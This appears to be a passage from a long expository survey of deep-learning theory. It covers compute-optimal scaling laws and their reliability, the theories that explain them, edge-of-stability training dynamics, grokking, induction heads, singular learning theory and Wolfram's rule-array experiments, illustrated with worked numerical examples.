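Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model, with N growing as the 0.73 power of compute. Developers followed this advice and trained several models with hundreds of billions of parameters on only about 300 billion tokens.

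In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, estimated the best division in three ways, and reached a different answer.

1. They trained each size of model for several different lengths of time, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best N grew as the 0.50 power of compute.
2. They fixed nine budgets and varied the size of the model within each. The loss was high for very small and very large models, with a minimum in between. The positions of the minima gave an exponent of 0.49.
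3. They fitted a formula to all the runs, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which gave 0.46. E is the irreducible loss, and the other terms are the cost of having a finite model and finite training.

A simplified version of the formula shows why model and data should grow together. Suppose the reducible loss is 1/N^⅓ + 1/D^⅓, in convenient units, and the budget allows N × D = 64.

| N | D | Reducible loss |
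|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 1 | 1.25 |

With 64 times the compute, the best N and D each grow eightfold, to 64, and the reducible loss is 0.5. If the exponents α and β differ, the best N grows as compute raised to the power β/(α + β).

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on a wide range of tests and is cheaper to run. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, although developers now often train small models for longer than the rule recommends, because a small model costs less to run.

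Details of measurement caused much of the disagreement. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for all their runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this made shorter training look worse than it was. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the discrepancy by counting the embeddings or leaving them out. Hoffmann and colleagues' third estimate also contained an error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication by the research group Epoch AI, found that a corrected fit agrees with their other two estimates. With the corrected exponents, about 0.35 for the model and 0.37 for data, the best N grows as the 0.51 power of compute.

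### How far a fitted law can be trusted

Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 and the corrected 0.35 describe the same type of model. Much of the difference probably comes from the irreducible loss, which Kaplan's formula omits. Suppose the irreducible loss is 2 and the rest halves with every tenfold increase in size, so that three models have losses of 3, 2.5 and 2.25. The true exponent is 0.30, but fitting a power law to the whole loss gives 0.08 between the first two models and 0.05 between the last two. Barkeshli and colleagues report that leaving out the irreducible loss can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

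Even with the right formula, the data may not determine how the curve continues beyond them. The Chinchilla formula has five adjustable numbers, and researchers often fit it to a few dozen training runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for other settings of the five numbers that fitted at least as well as the one found by the standard method. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

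Some of this spread arises because the standard method doesn't find the best fit, but some remains even with a better search. In an artificial example, two curves that were both within 1% of the best fit disagreed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of good fits, and provide an algorithm guaranteed to bound it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many leave out details needed to repeat the fit, and that fitting choices can change the conclusions.

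Advice about dividing compute between model size and training data is more robust than long-range forecasts of loss. The minima in the second method lie within the range of the data, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the guidance held up.

### From loss to abilities

A forecast of a language model's loss isn't enough to tell what the model will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how loss relates to performance. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

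The pattern for a single task could also depend on how researchers set up the test. On a set of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. The text used to measure the loss mattered too. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web text, the ranking of two training collections for a question-answering task reversed. They caution that their evidence comes from two existing projects, and that better methods might make such forecasts more reliable.

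Some sudden jumps come from the way a task is scored. Suppose a problem has ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model's accuracy on each step improved gradually. Lourie and colleagues accept that a finer measure removes some jumps, but cite work in which others remained.

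*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have matching abilities, even if their sizes, architectures and hyperparameters differ. A developer who has measured how loss relates to performance on a task can therefore reuse that relationship for a new architecture trained on the same data. Nobody can yet derive the relationship, so developers have to measure it again for each new task or dataset.

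### Power laws in natural data

Many explanations of scaling laws start from power laws in natural data. The best known is Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth most common word is about ten times as frequent as the hundredth. Similarly, in the spectra of photographs, the strength of a pattern falls as a power of its fineness. The statistical connection between two words also fades slowly, as a power of the distance between them. This may be because language is hierarchical, with words inside phrases and phrases inside sentences.

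In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network learns separate skills, starting with those needed most often. Suppose the r-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to r^(−1.5). A model that has learned the first n skills fails whenever one of the others is needed, and the frequencies of those others add up to a total roughly proportional to n^(−0.5). Learning four times as many skills therefore halves the reducible loss. In general, if the frequency is proportional to r^(−a), the reducible loss is proportional to n^(−(a − 1)).

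Maloney and colleagues (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, found a similar relationship in a model with random features, where a power law in the data's spectrum produced a power law in the loss. The loss stopped falling where the power law in the data ended. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, applied the idea to a simple language model that predicts each token from the one before it. They derived the model's loss from its width, its vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent, and the predicted curves closely matched results on two collections of English text.

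*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) gives a different explanation, based on the dimension of the data. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but photographs of faces vary in far fewer ways, such as angle, lighting and expression. If the data vary in d independent ways, halving the gap between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 4 times as many when d is 2 and about 1,000 times as many when d is 10. If a network's error is proportional to the gap, the exponent is 1/d. This would explain why Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures left the exponent unchanged.

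None of these arguments shows that the data must contain power laws for the loss to follow one. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point in random walks between 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 random links. Neither the links nor the walks followed a power law, but the loss still fell as one, with an exponent of about 0.75 for the amount of data and 1.03 for model size. The fits were about as good as for natural language.

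### An exponent derived from the statistics of language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and calculated an exponent for real text. Their theory applies when data are the only limit, and it uses two measured properties of the text. One is how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they describe as n^(−β). The other is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict with more preceding text. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^(−γ), where n is now the number of preceding tokens seen.

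1. A sample of P tokens contains random fluctuations of a size proportional to 1/√P. A learner can't detect a connection weaker than this.
2. The connection between tokens n apart is therefore detectable only if n^(−β) is larger than about P^(−½), which means that n must be less than about P^(1/(2β)). This is the longest stretch of context that the learner can use.
3. If the learner makes good use of everything within that stretch, its reducible loss is the uncertainty left at that length. Substituting P^(1/(2β)) for n in n^(−γ) gives P^(−γ/(2β)).

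The predicted exponent is γ/(2β), with no free parameters. Cagnetta and colleagues tested it by training small transformers from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-written stories, and on Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent | Overlaps the predicted range for up to 10 of the first 12 points | Overlaps it for all 8 points |

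On TinyStories, ten times as much data should let a model use 3.7 times as much context and reduce the reducible loss by about 35%. In a more detailed test of the theory, Cagnetta and colleagues plotted loss against data separately for each context length. When they rescaled the curves using β and γ, the curves approximately coincided, as the theory predicts.

This is the closest anyone has come to deriving a language model's scaling exponent, but it still requires training models. Counting words is enough to find β, but there are too many possible passages to find γ the same way, so Cagnetta and colleagues trained models and measured how their loss fell with context. Different architectures gave nearly the same γ, which suggests that it is a property of the text. The theory gives only the slope of the curve, not its height. It also assumes that the network learns quickly within the usable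 context, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect not to hold for shallow networks and kernel methods. In their experiments the usable context reached a few tens of tokens, compared with more than 100,000 for current commercial models.

### Superposition

Another explanation is based on the network instead of the data. A language model represents each of more than 50,000 tokens as a direction in a space with at most a few thousand dimensions. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles, so the representations must overlap, which is called superposition. Three directions in a plane, for example, can be at most 120 degrees apart, and each then overlaps with the others by half its length. When many directions share m dimensions as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between any two is about 1/m.

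In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a small network to compress and reconstruct lists of features and varied how many features it represented at once. When it represented only the most common features, the loss followed the a − 1 rule from the skills account. When it represented all the features in superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m for a wide range of distributions of feature frequency, including some that weren't power laws.

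Liu and colleagues then examined four families of public language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depended on size fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. For the Chinchilla models they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent near 1, so Michaud's account would give a loss exponent near 0 if its skills were tokens. These results favour superposition as the explanation for the effect of width, although larger models in these families also have more layers, so the effects of width and depth are hard to separate. Liu and colleagues did not solve their small model mathematically or explain why language models use so much superposition.

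Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine this result with two others into a single formula:

L = L₀ + c₁/D^⅓ + c₂/width + c₃/depth.

They attribute the exponent of ⅓ to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and the effect of depth to layers that average out one another's errors. The number of parameters, N, is about 12 × width² × depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^⅓, so the loss from limited size falls as N^(−⅓). With the best division of compute, C, the whole reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), or about 32% for each tenfold increase. The formula fits the published losses of three families of models.

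If this is right, changes to the data or the architecture will mostly alter the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃. An engineer could use them to calculate a good shape for the network, which for Chinchilla is a width-to-depth ratio of about 64. This falls short of deriving a design from first principles, because the coefficients are fitted to the losses of models already trained. The exact ratio also matters little, since any value from about 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the reducible loss.

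The theories disagree about the effect of data. Liu and Gore predict an exponent of ⅓ for almost any text, while Cagnetta and colleagues predict 0.14 to 0.19, depending on the text. Liu and Gore suggest that the lower values describe an early stage of training, before the model makes confident predictions. The measured exponents don't settle the disagreement. They range from Kaplan's 0.095 to about 0.5 for the two-layer transformers of Barkeshli and colleagues, and the studies used different formulas, models and ranges of data. A more direct test would be to train well beyond the early stage on two kinds of text with different values of γ/(2β). According to the survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), rigorous proofs of scaling laws don't yet cover transformers.

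### The edge of stability

Scaling laws describe the result of training. Another regularity concerns what happens during training, and theorists have explained more of it than they have of scaling laws. It involves the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the slope changes as the weights change. The curvature differs by direction, and a network's sharpness is the curvature in the most curved direction. This is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

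High curvature can make gradient descent unstable. For a single weight w with the loss ½kw², k is the curvature and the best value of w is 0. The slope is kw, so a step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηk)w. If η is 0.1, a curvature of 19 multiplies w by −0.9 at every step, while a curvature of 21 multiplies it by −1.1 and so moves it further from 0.

| Step | w, if k = 19 | w, if k = 21 |
|---|---|---|
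| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 3 | −0.73 | −1.33 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 117 |

Both sequences jump from one side of the minimum to the other, but the first shrinks and the second grows. The boundary is k = 2/η, which here is 20. The one-weight machine in the first section had a curvature of 1, so its boundary was a learning rate of 2. At a rate of 2.5, each step moved the weight further from the answer.

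In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that networks can train without a learning rate η small enough to keep 2/η above the sharpness. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 photographs, using the whole training set for every step. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached about 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but continued to fall over longer periods. With a different learning rate, the sharpness levelled off at the new value of 2/η. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

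### Why sharpness stops rising

On a loss with fixed curvature, the jumps would grow without limit. In a real network the curvature depends on the weights, and the jumps themselves can reduce it. A loss with two weights, x and y, is enough to show how:

loss = ½yx² − 0.02y.

The curvature in the x direction is y. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies x by (1 − 0.1y) and adds 0.1 × (0.02 − ½x²) to y.

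1. While x is close to 0, y rises by about 0.002 per step. The second term of the loss was chosen to produce this rise.
2. When y passes 20, x starts to jump from side to side in growing steps.
3. Once x is larger than 0.2 in either direction, ½x² exceeds 0.02 and y starts to fall.
4. When y drops below 20, the jumps shrink, and eventually y begins to rise again.

The curvature therefore moves back and forth across 20. Alex Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the same mechanism, which they named self-stabilisation, operates in much more general losses. Simon and colleagues explain that the mechanism depends on the third derivatives of the loss, which describe how the curvature changes as the weights move. These derivatives are zero for a quadratic loss, so an analysis based on a quadratic predicts that training will fail.

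*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025), by Cohen and colleagues, uses this account to predict the path of the weights. It treats the path as a smooth average curve, called the central flow, with oscillations around it. In the two-weight example, x averages 0. For the curvature to stay at 20, ½x² must average 0.02, so the typical size of x must be about 0.2. This calculation gives the size of the jumps and their average effect without following each one. According to Simon and colleagues, such predictions closely match the paths of real networks. Theorists are still refining the approach. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes another smooth model of training at the edge of stability, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) connects central flow with alternative models.

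The edge of stability allows a narrow prediction before training. Someone who knows only the learning rate can predict where the sharpness will level off, provided that it rises far enough and each step uses the whole training set. Most practical training uses a small random batch for each step, which adds noise and makes the level harder to predict.

Self-stabilisation explains why sharpness stops rising, but not why it rises. The two-weight example included a term added to make it rise. In the network that multiplies its input by w and then by v, sharpness rises without such a term. If the correct answer is 2 and both weights start near 0 and stay equal, the sharpness begins near 2, dips to 1, and ends at 4. With one layer it would stay at 1. Theorists have proved that sharpness rises in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic ones, so they can't calculate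 when, or whether, a given network will reach the edge.

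## What forms inside a network as it learns

Loss and sharpness each summarize a whole network in one number, so neither shows how the network reaches its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a trained network carry out which computations. Simon and colleagues compare this field to biology, and hope that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, will be the corresponding physics. In a few small networks, researchers have worked out the network's whole method from its weights and followed how that method developed during training.

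### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in arithmetic tables. Many of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 90 + 10 = 3 modulo 97. Each number appeared as an abstract symbol, so the network could learn about its size or order only from the equations. The researchers trained the network on part of a table and tested it on the rest.

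In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half it did little better than chance until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They named this delayed generalisation grokking. An engineer who stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

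The delay before the network generalised was longest when data were scarce. On one task, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose together. On a few operations the network never generalised within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, so grokking isn't peculiar to one kind of task. The paper also eliminated it in arithmetic.

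### The algorithm in the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalised after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and they worked out from its weights how it did the sums. A clock face, where 7 + 8 = 3, can illustrate the method.

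1. The network turns each number into a position on a circle. Measured clockwise from the top, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. It stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are −0.87 and −0.5 for 7, and −0.5 and −0.87 for 8.
2. It adds the angles by multiplying these values, using the rules cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b. The results are 0 and 1, which is the position at 90°, or three o'clock.
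3. It gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the position it has found. The highest score wins.

With one circle, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87, a narrow lead. The network widens the lead by adding scores from several circles that turn at different speeds. Here the second circle turns 150° per hour instead of 30°.

| Answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
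|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five circles. To check their account, they replaced its output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and its test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing all the others lowered it. When they blocked the ten values that carry the cosines and sines to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

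Once they knew the five frequencies, they looked for them in earlier copies of the network. They measured how well each copy did with only these frequencies (the restricted loss) and how well it did on the training pairs without them (the excluded loss).

| Epochs | Restricted and excluded loss | Ordinary training and test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Excluded loss falls as the network memorises | Training loss falls, test loss stays high |
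| 1,400–9,400 | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises | Both stay flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Restricted loss keeps falling and excluded loss levels off | Test loss drops suddenly |

The network was therefore building the trigonometric method throughout the long plateau, but test accuracy jumped only when the network discarded what it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Once the training loss is near zero, the penalty favours the trigonometric method, which needs smaller weights than memorising does. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regulariser. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, so weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking.

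The idea of two competing methods also led Varma and colleagues to predict "ungrokking", which they then observed, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when its training continues on too little data.

The restricted and excluded losses are less useful for prediction, because calculating them requires the frequencies from the finished network. According to the survey, such measures typically have this limitation. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will happen. Researchers also can't generally predict which algorithm will form. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that transformers learn modular addition by either this "Clock" algorithm or another called "Pizza", and says that explaining how training leads to them is an open problem.

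### Induction heads

Language models are a second well-studied case. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which copies information from selected earlier tokens to the current position. Transformers also show in-context learning, which means they predict a text better as they see more of it, although their weights don't change. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured this as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and on the 500th.

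They attribute much of this ability to induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. If a story has already mentioned "The Dursleys", which the model reads as "The", "D", "urs" and "leys", and the latest token is "urs" again, an induction head predicts "leys".

1. A head in an early layer has copied information about the preceding token into every position. The position of the earlier "leys" therefore carries the information "preceded by urs".
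2. The induction head, in a later layer, looks for a position that was preceded by the current token. It finds "leys" and makes that token more probable as the next one.

The same procedure works for random tokens, so it isn't a table of memorised phrases. It can also mislead the model. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", models with induction heads were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

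Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers throughout training. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a bump. None of this happened in one-layer models, which can't pass information from one head to another.

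The timing could have another explanation, such as the model learning at that point to combine its layers for many purposes. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that a single head could use the previous token as well as the current one. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning too, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The researchers also switched off heads one at a time in small attention-only models and found that nearly all in-context learning depended on the induction heads.

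For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested larger models on artificial sequences of tokens. When all induction heads were switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. So the models needed induction heads for that task, but they may also use other mechanisms on ordinary text.

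*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) predicts how long an induction head takes to appear in a simplified case, a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. The paper proves that training moves the weights in only 19 independent directions, and finds that three of these account for the induction head. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so it takes about four times as long when the texts are twice as long.

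### Singular learning theory

Researchers worked out both of these mechanisms by hand. They can estimate the learning coefficient, λ, without knowing what a network computes. This quantity comes from the statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory and measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks.

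In the wx + b example from the first section, every point on the line w + b = 2 fits the one training example. The settings with low loss form a strip along this line with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If we add the example x = 2, y = 4, then only w = 2 and b = 0 fit both examples. The strip becomes an ellipse whose length and width are both proportional to √ε, so λ is 1.

A solution is degenerate if some small changes to the weights leave the loss the same. Each fully constrained weight normally adds ½ to λ, a direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance adds ¼, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. Large networks have many degenerate directions, so λ can be far below half the number of weights.

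Watanabe's theory describes a Bayesian learner, which considers all weight settings at once and gives more probability to those that explain the data better. With n examples, it concentrates near the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ ln n,

leaving out smaller terms. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 20.

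| Examples | Simple solution | Complicated solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 188 |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 684 |

The learner switches from the simple solution to the complicated one at about 2,300 examples. It may go through a series of such transitions as data accumulate. When two solutions have the same loss, it favors the one with the lower λ, which is another form of simplicity bias. Gradient descent instead follows one setting of the weights. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the connection between the two as an analogy that still needs explaining.

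Hoogland and colleagues tested the analogy on a language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated λ throughout training by sampling weight settings near the current one and measuring how much higher the loss was on average. The estimate rose and fell, with brief plateaus that divided training into five stages. In the first, the model learned which tokens commonly follow which, and in the second, it learned longer phrases. The two heads of the induction mechanism began to form in the third and fourth stages. Runs from other random starting weights had similar stages. The fifth stage still has no clear interpretation, according to *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025).

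*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of estimate to Pythia, a family of public language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with a higher estimated λ were harder to compress. The relationship was nearly linear over much of training when compression meant storing the weights less precisely. This links λ to the compression bounds on test error. It also helps check the estimates, because nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer.

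The later paper *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives reason for caution about these estimates. It found that the usual sampling method moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions, so the method doesn't measure the solution's immediate surroundings, which the theory requires it to do. The paper develops a more local method and compares its results with a bracket-matching mechanism in a billion-parameter Pythia model, identified by switching off and altering parts of the model.

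One study used 154 saved copies of a model to compare how steeply the loss rose when each part's weights changed, as estimated by λ, with how much the predictions depended on that part. Changes in the two had a typical correlation of 0.51. The correlation was still 0.50 when each part's λ was compared with the median dependence across all parts, so λ mostly follows a trend in the whole model. At the end of training, the ranking of parts by λ had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by importance for artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 for brackets in natural text. Estimates of λ may help show when a model is changing, but they are not yet a reliable guide to which part is responsible.

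### Whether different networks learn the same thing

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. If networks with different architectures and starting weights do end up with similar internals, a theory might be able to use the data alone to predict much of what they learn.

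*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the test with 1,024 pictures and matching texts, and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. It found two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. Representations with more dimensions score higher on many similarity measures, even when the two models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

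To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only similarity above what chance would explain. The correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for another measure, which takes each item's ten nearest neighbours in one model and counts how many are also among its ten nearest in the other. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

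*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers linked all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then compared the trees. More capable models agreed more on which items were linked, but this trend faded when the link lengths also had to match.

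These results suggest that data determine some of what a network learns, whatever its architecture. But two models can both represent a picture of a cat as more similar to a picture of a dog than to a picture of a car, and still compute this in different ways. The Clock and Pizza networks learned to do the same arithmetic with different algorithms.

### Using training data to choose an algorithm

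Researchers have begun to influence which mechanism forms. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) estimated how giving more weight to each training example would alter the region of low loss around a solution, then used these estimates to change the training data. Their first experiment used the 3-million-parameter language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. When they gave no weight to the tokens most closely connected with induction, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they gave those tokens four times the normal weight, the heads formed sooner, and a model often had three instead of one or two.

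A second experiment trained networks to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. A network could learn to check the nesting, or only to check that there are as many opening as closing brackets. These two algorithms disagree about strings such as "))((", so Wang and Murfet left such strings out of training and used them afterwards to find out which algorithm a network had learned. Networks trained on the original data judged 31% of these strings correctly on average, because most had learned to count.

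To favour counting, Wang and Murfet added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. These strings raised λ for the nesting algorithm, and all 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count. To favour nesting, they added strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, which should have raised λ for counting. Average accuracy rose to only 50%. λ had fallen for both algorithms, and more for nesting, so this second intervention worked for a different reason than they intended.

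Wang and Murfet chose these strings by studying 30 trained networks, of which some already used one algorithm and some the other. Their method changes how likely training is to produce each of the algorithms it already finds. Nobody can yet specify a new algorithm and calculate which data would produce it. This limit hardly matters for brackets, because a programmer can write either algorithm in a few lines. But nobody knows the rules for tasks such as recognising a spoken word, so researchers would first have to discover a good algorithm inside a trained network.

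## Learning from simple rules in automata, materials and brains

Wolfram doubts that trained systems usually contain an algorithm that people could recognise and write down. He also thinks learning needs very little of a neural network's machinery. To test this, he built systems without numerical weights and trained them by random trial and error.

### Rule arrays

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that changes in steps. Each cell is black or white, and a rule sets its next colour from the colours of nearby cells. Ordinarily, every cell follows the same rule at every step, but in a rule array each cell has its own rule at each step, taken from a short list. The choice of rules takes the place of the weights in a neural network.

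One of Wolfram's lists contains only two rules, AND and XOR. Each rule sets a cell's colour based on two neighbouring cells in the row above. AND makes the cell black if both are black, while XOR makes it black if exactly one is.

1. Choose a goal, such as a pattern that starts from one black cell and dies out after exactly 30 steps.
2. Pick a place in the array at random and switch its rule.
3. Run the array. If the result is further from the goal, undo the switch. Otherwise keep it, even if it made no difference.
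4. Repeat until the array reaches the goal.

As a small example, suppose the goal is a lifetime of three steps and every place starts with And. The top row has one black cell, in column 0. Each cell in later rows depends on the cell directly above it and on that cell's left neighbour.

| Change tried | Lifetime | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | |
| Row 1, column 0 to Xor | 1 | Keep |
| Row 3, column 1 to Xor | 1 | Keep |
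| Row 1, column 0 back to And | 0 | Undo |
| Row 2, column 0 to Xor | 3 | Keep |

The change in row 3 had no effect at first, but the final jump from 1 to 3 depended on it. Wolfram's larger runs also had long plateaus and sudden jumps. In one run with a goal of 30 steps, he tried 1,705 changes and kept 780.

He also trained a rule array to compute a step-like function. The position of a single black cell in the first row stood for the input x, and the position of a black cell in the last row stood for the output. After 50,000 random changes, the array closely approximated the function. The training examples covered every possible input, so the result shows that random changes can fit a function but gives little evidence about generalisation.

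Wolfram then tried something closer to gradient descent, testing every possible single change and making the best one. This method soon got stuck on the step-like function. It is also slow, because an array with 100 rows and 100 columns has 10,000 possible changes, and testing each one means recomputing up to 10,000 cells. A single training step therefore takes about 100 million operations. Backpropagation lets neural networks avoid testing each change separately, and Wolfram found an approximate version of it for rule arrays.

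### The irreducibility argument

The trained arrays look random. A person can get a chosen lifetime by putting one rule in the right place, but random changes normally lead to something much more complicated. Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated behaviour that happens to give the right answers, rather than building a mechanism. The process is like building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where only the supply of stones explains the pattern.

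He goes on to argue that there will be no general science of machine learning of the traditional mathematical kind.

1. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its result, so that the only way to find out what it does is to run every step.
2. Even very simple programs often behave like this, so a search through many programs will tend to find irreducible ones.
3. The answers of a trained system then come from a process that nobody can summarise. Anyone can trace its steps, but there is no shorter account of why it works.

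Wolfram inferred that his arrays are irreducible from how complicated they look, but he didn't prove it. His tasks were also tiny, and his procedure kept any change that didn't make the results worse, so nothing favoured a tidy solution over a messy one. Larger networks do sometimes develop a readable mechanism, such as the trigonometric method for modular addition, which weight decay seems to favour.

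A system's averages can also be predictable even when its details are not. Nobody can follow all the molecules in a gas, but its pressure obeys a simple law. Wolfram accepts this and notes that large learning systems have smooth training curves, but he doubts that such regularities will reveal much about how a system processes information. The evidence on this is mixed, since developers can forecast a language model's loss fairly well but its performance on particular tasks much less reliably. Even if he is right about the details of a trained system, a theory of coarser quantities, such as loss, remains possible.

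### Emergent Models

Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Models*, trained similar systems on a wider range of tasks. Three of the five authors work with the Wolfram Institute, but some of the paper's results count against Wolfram's view.

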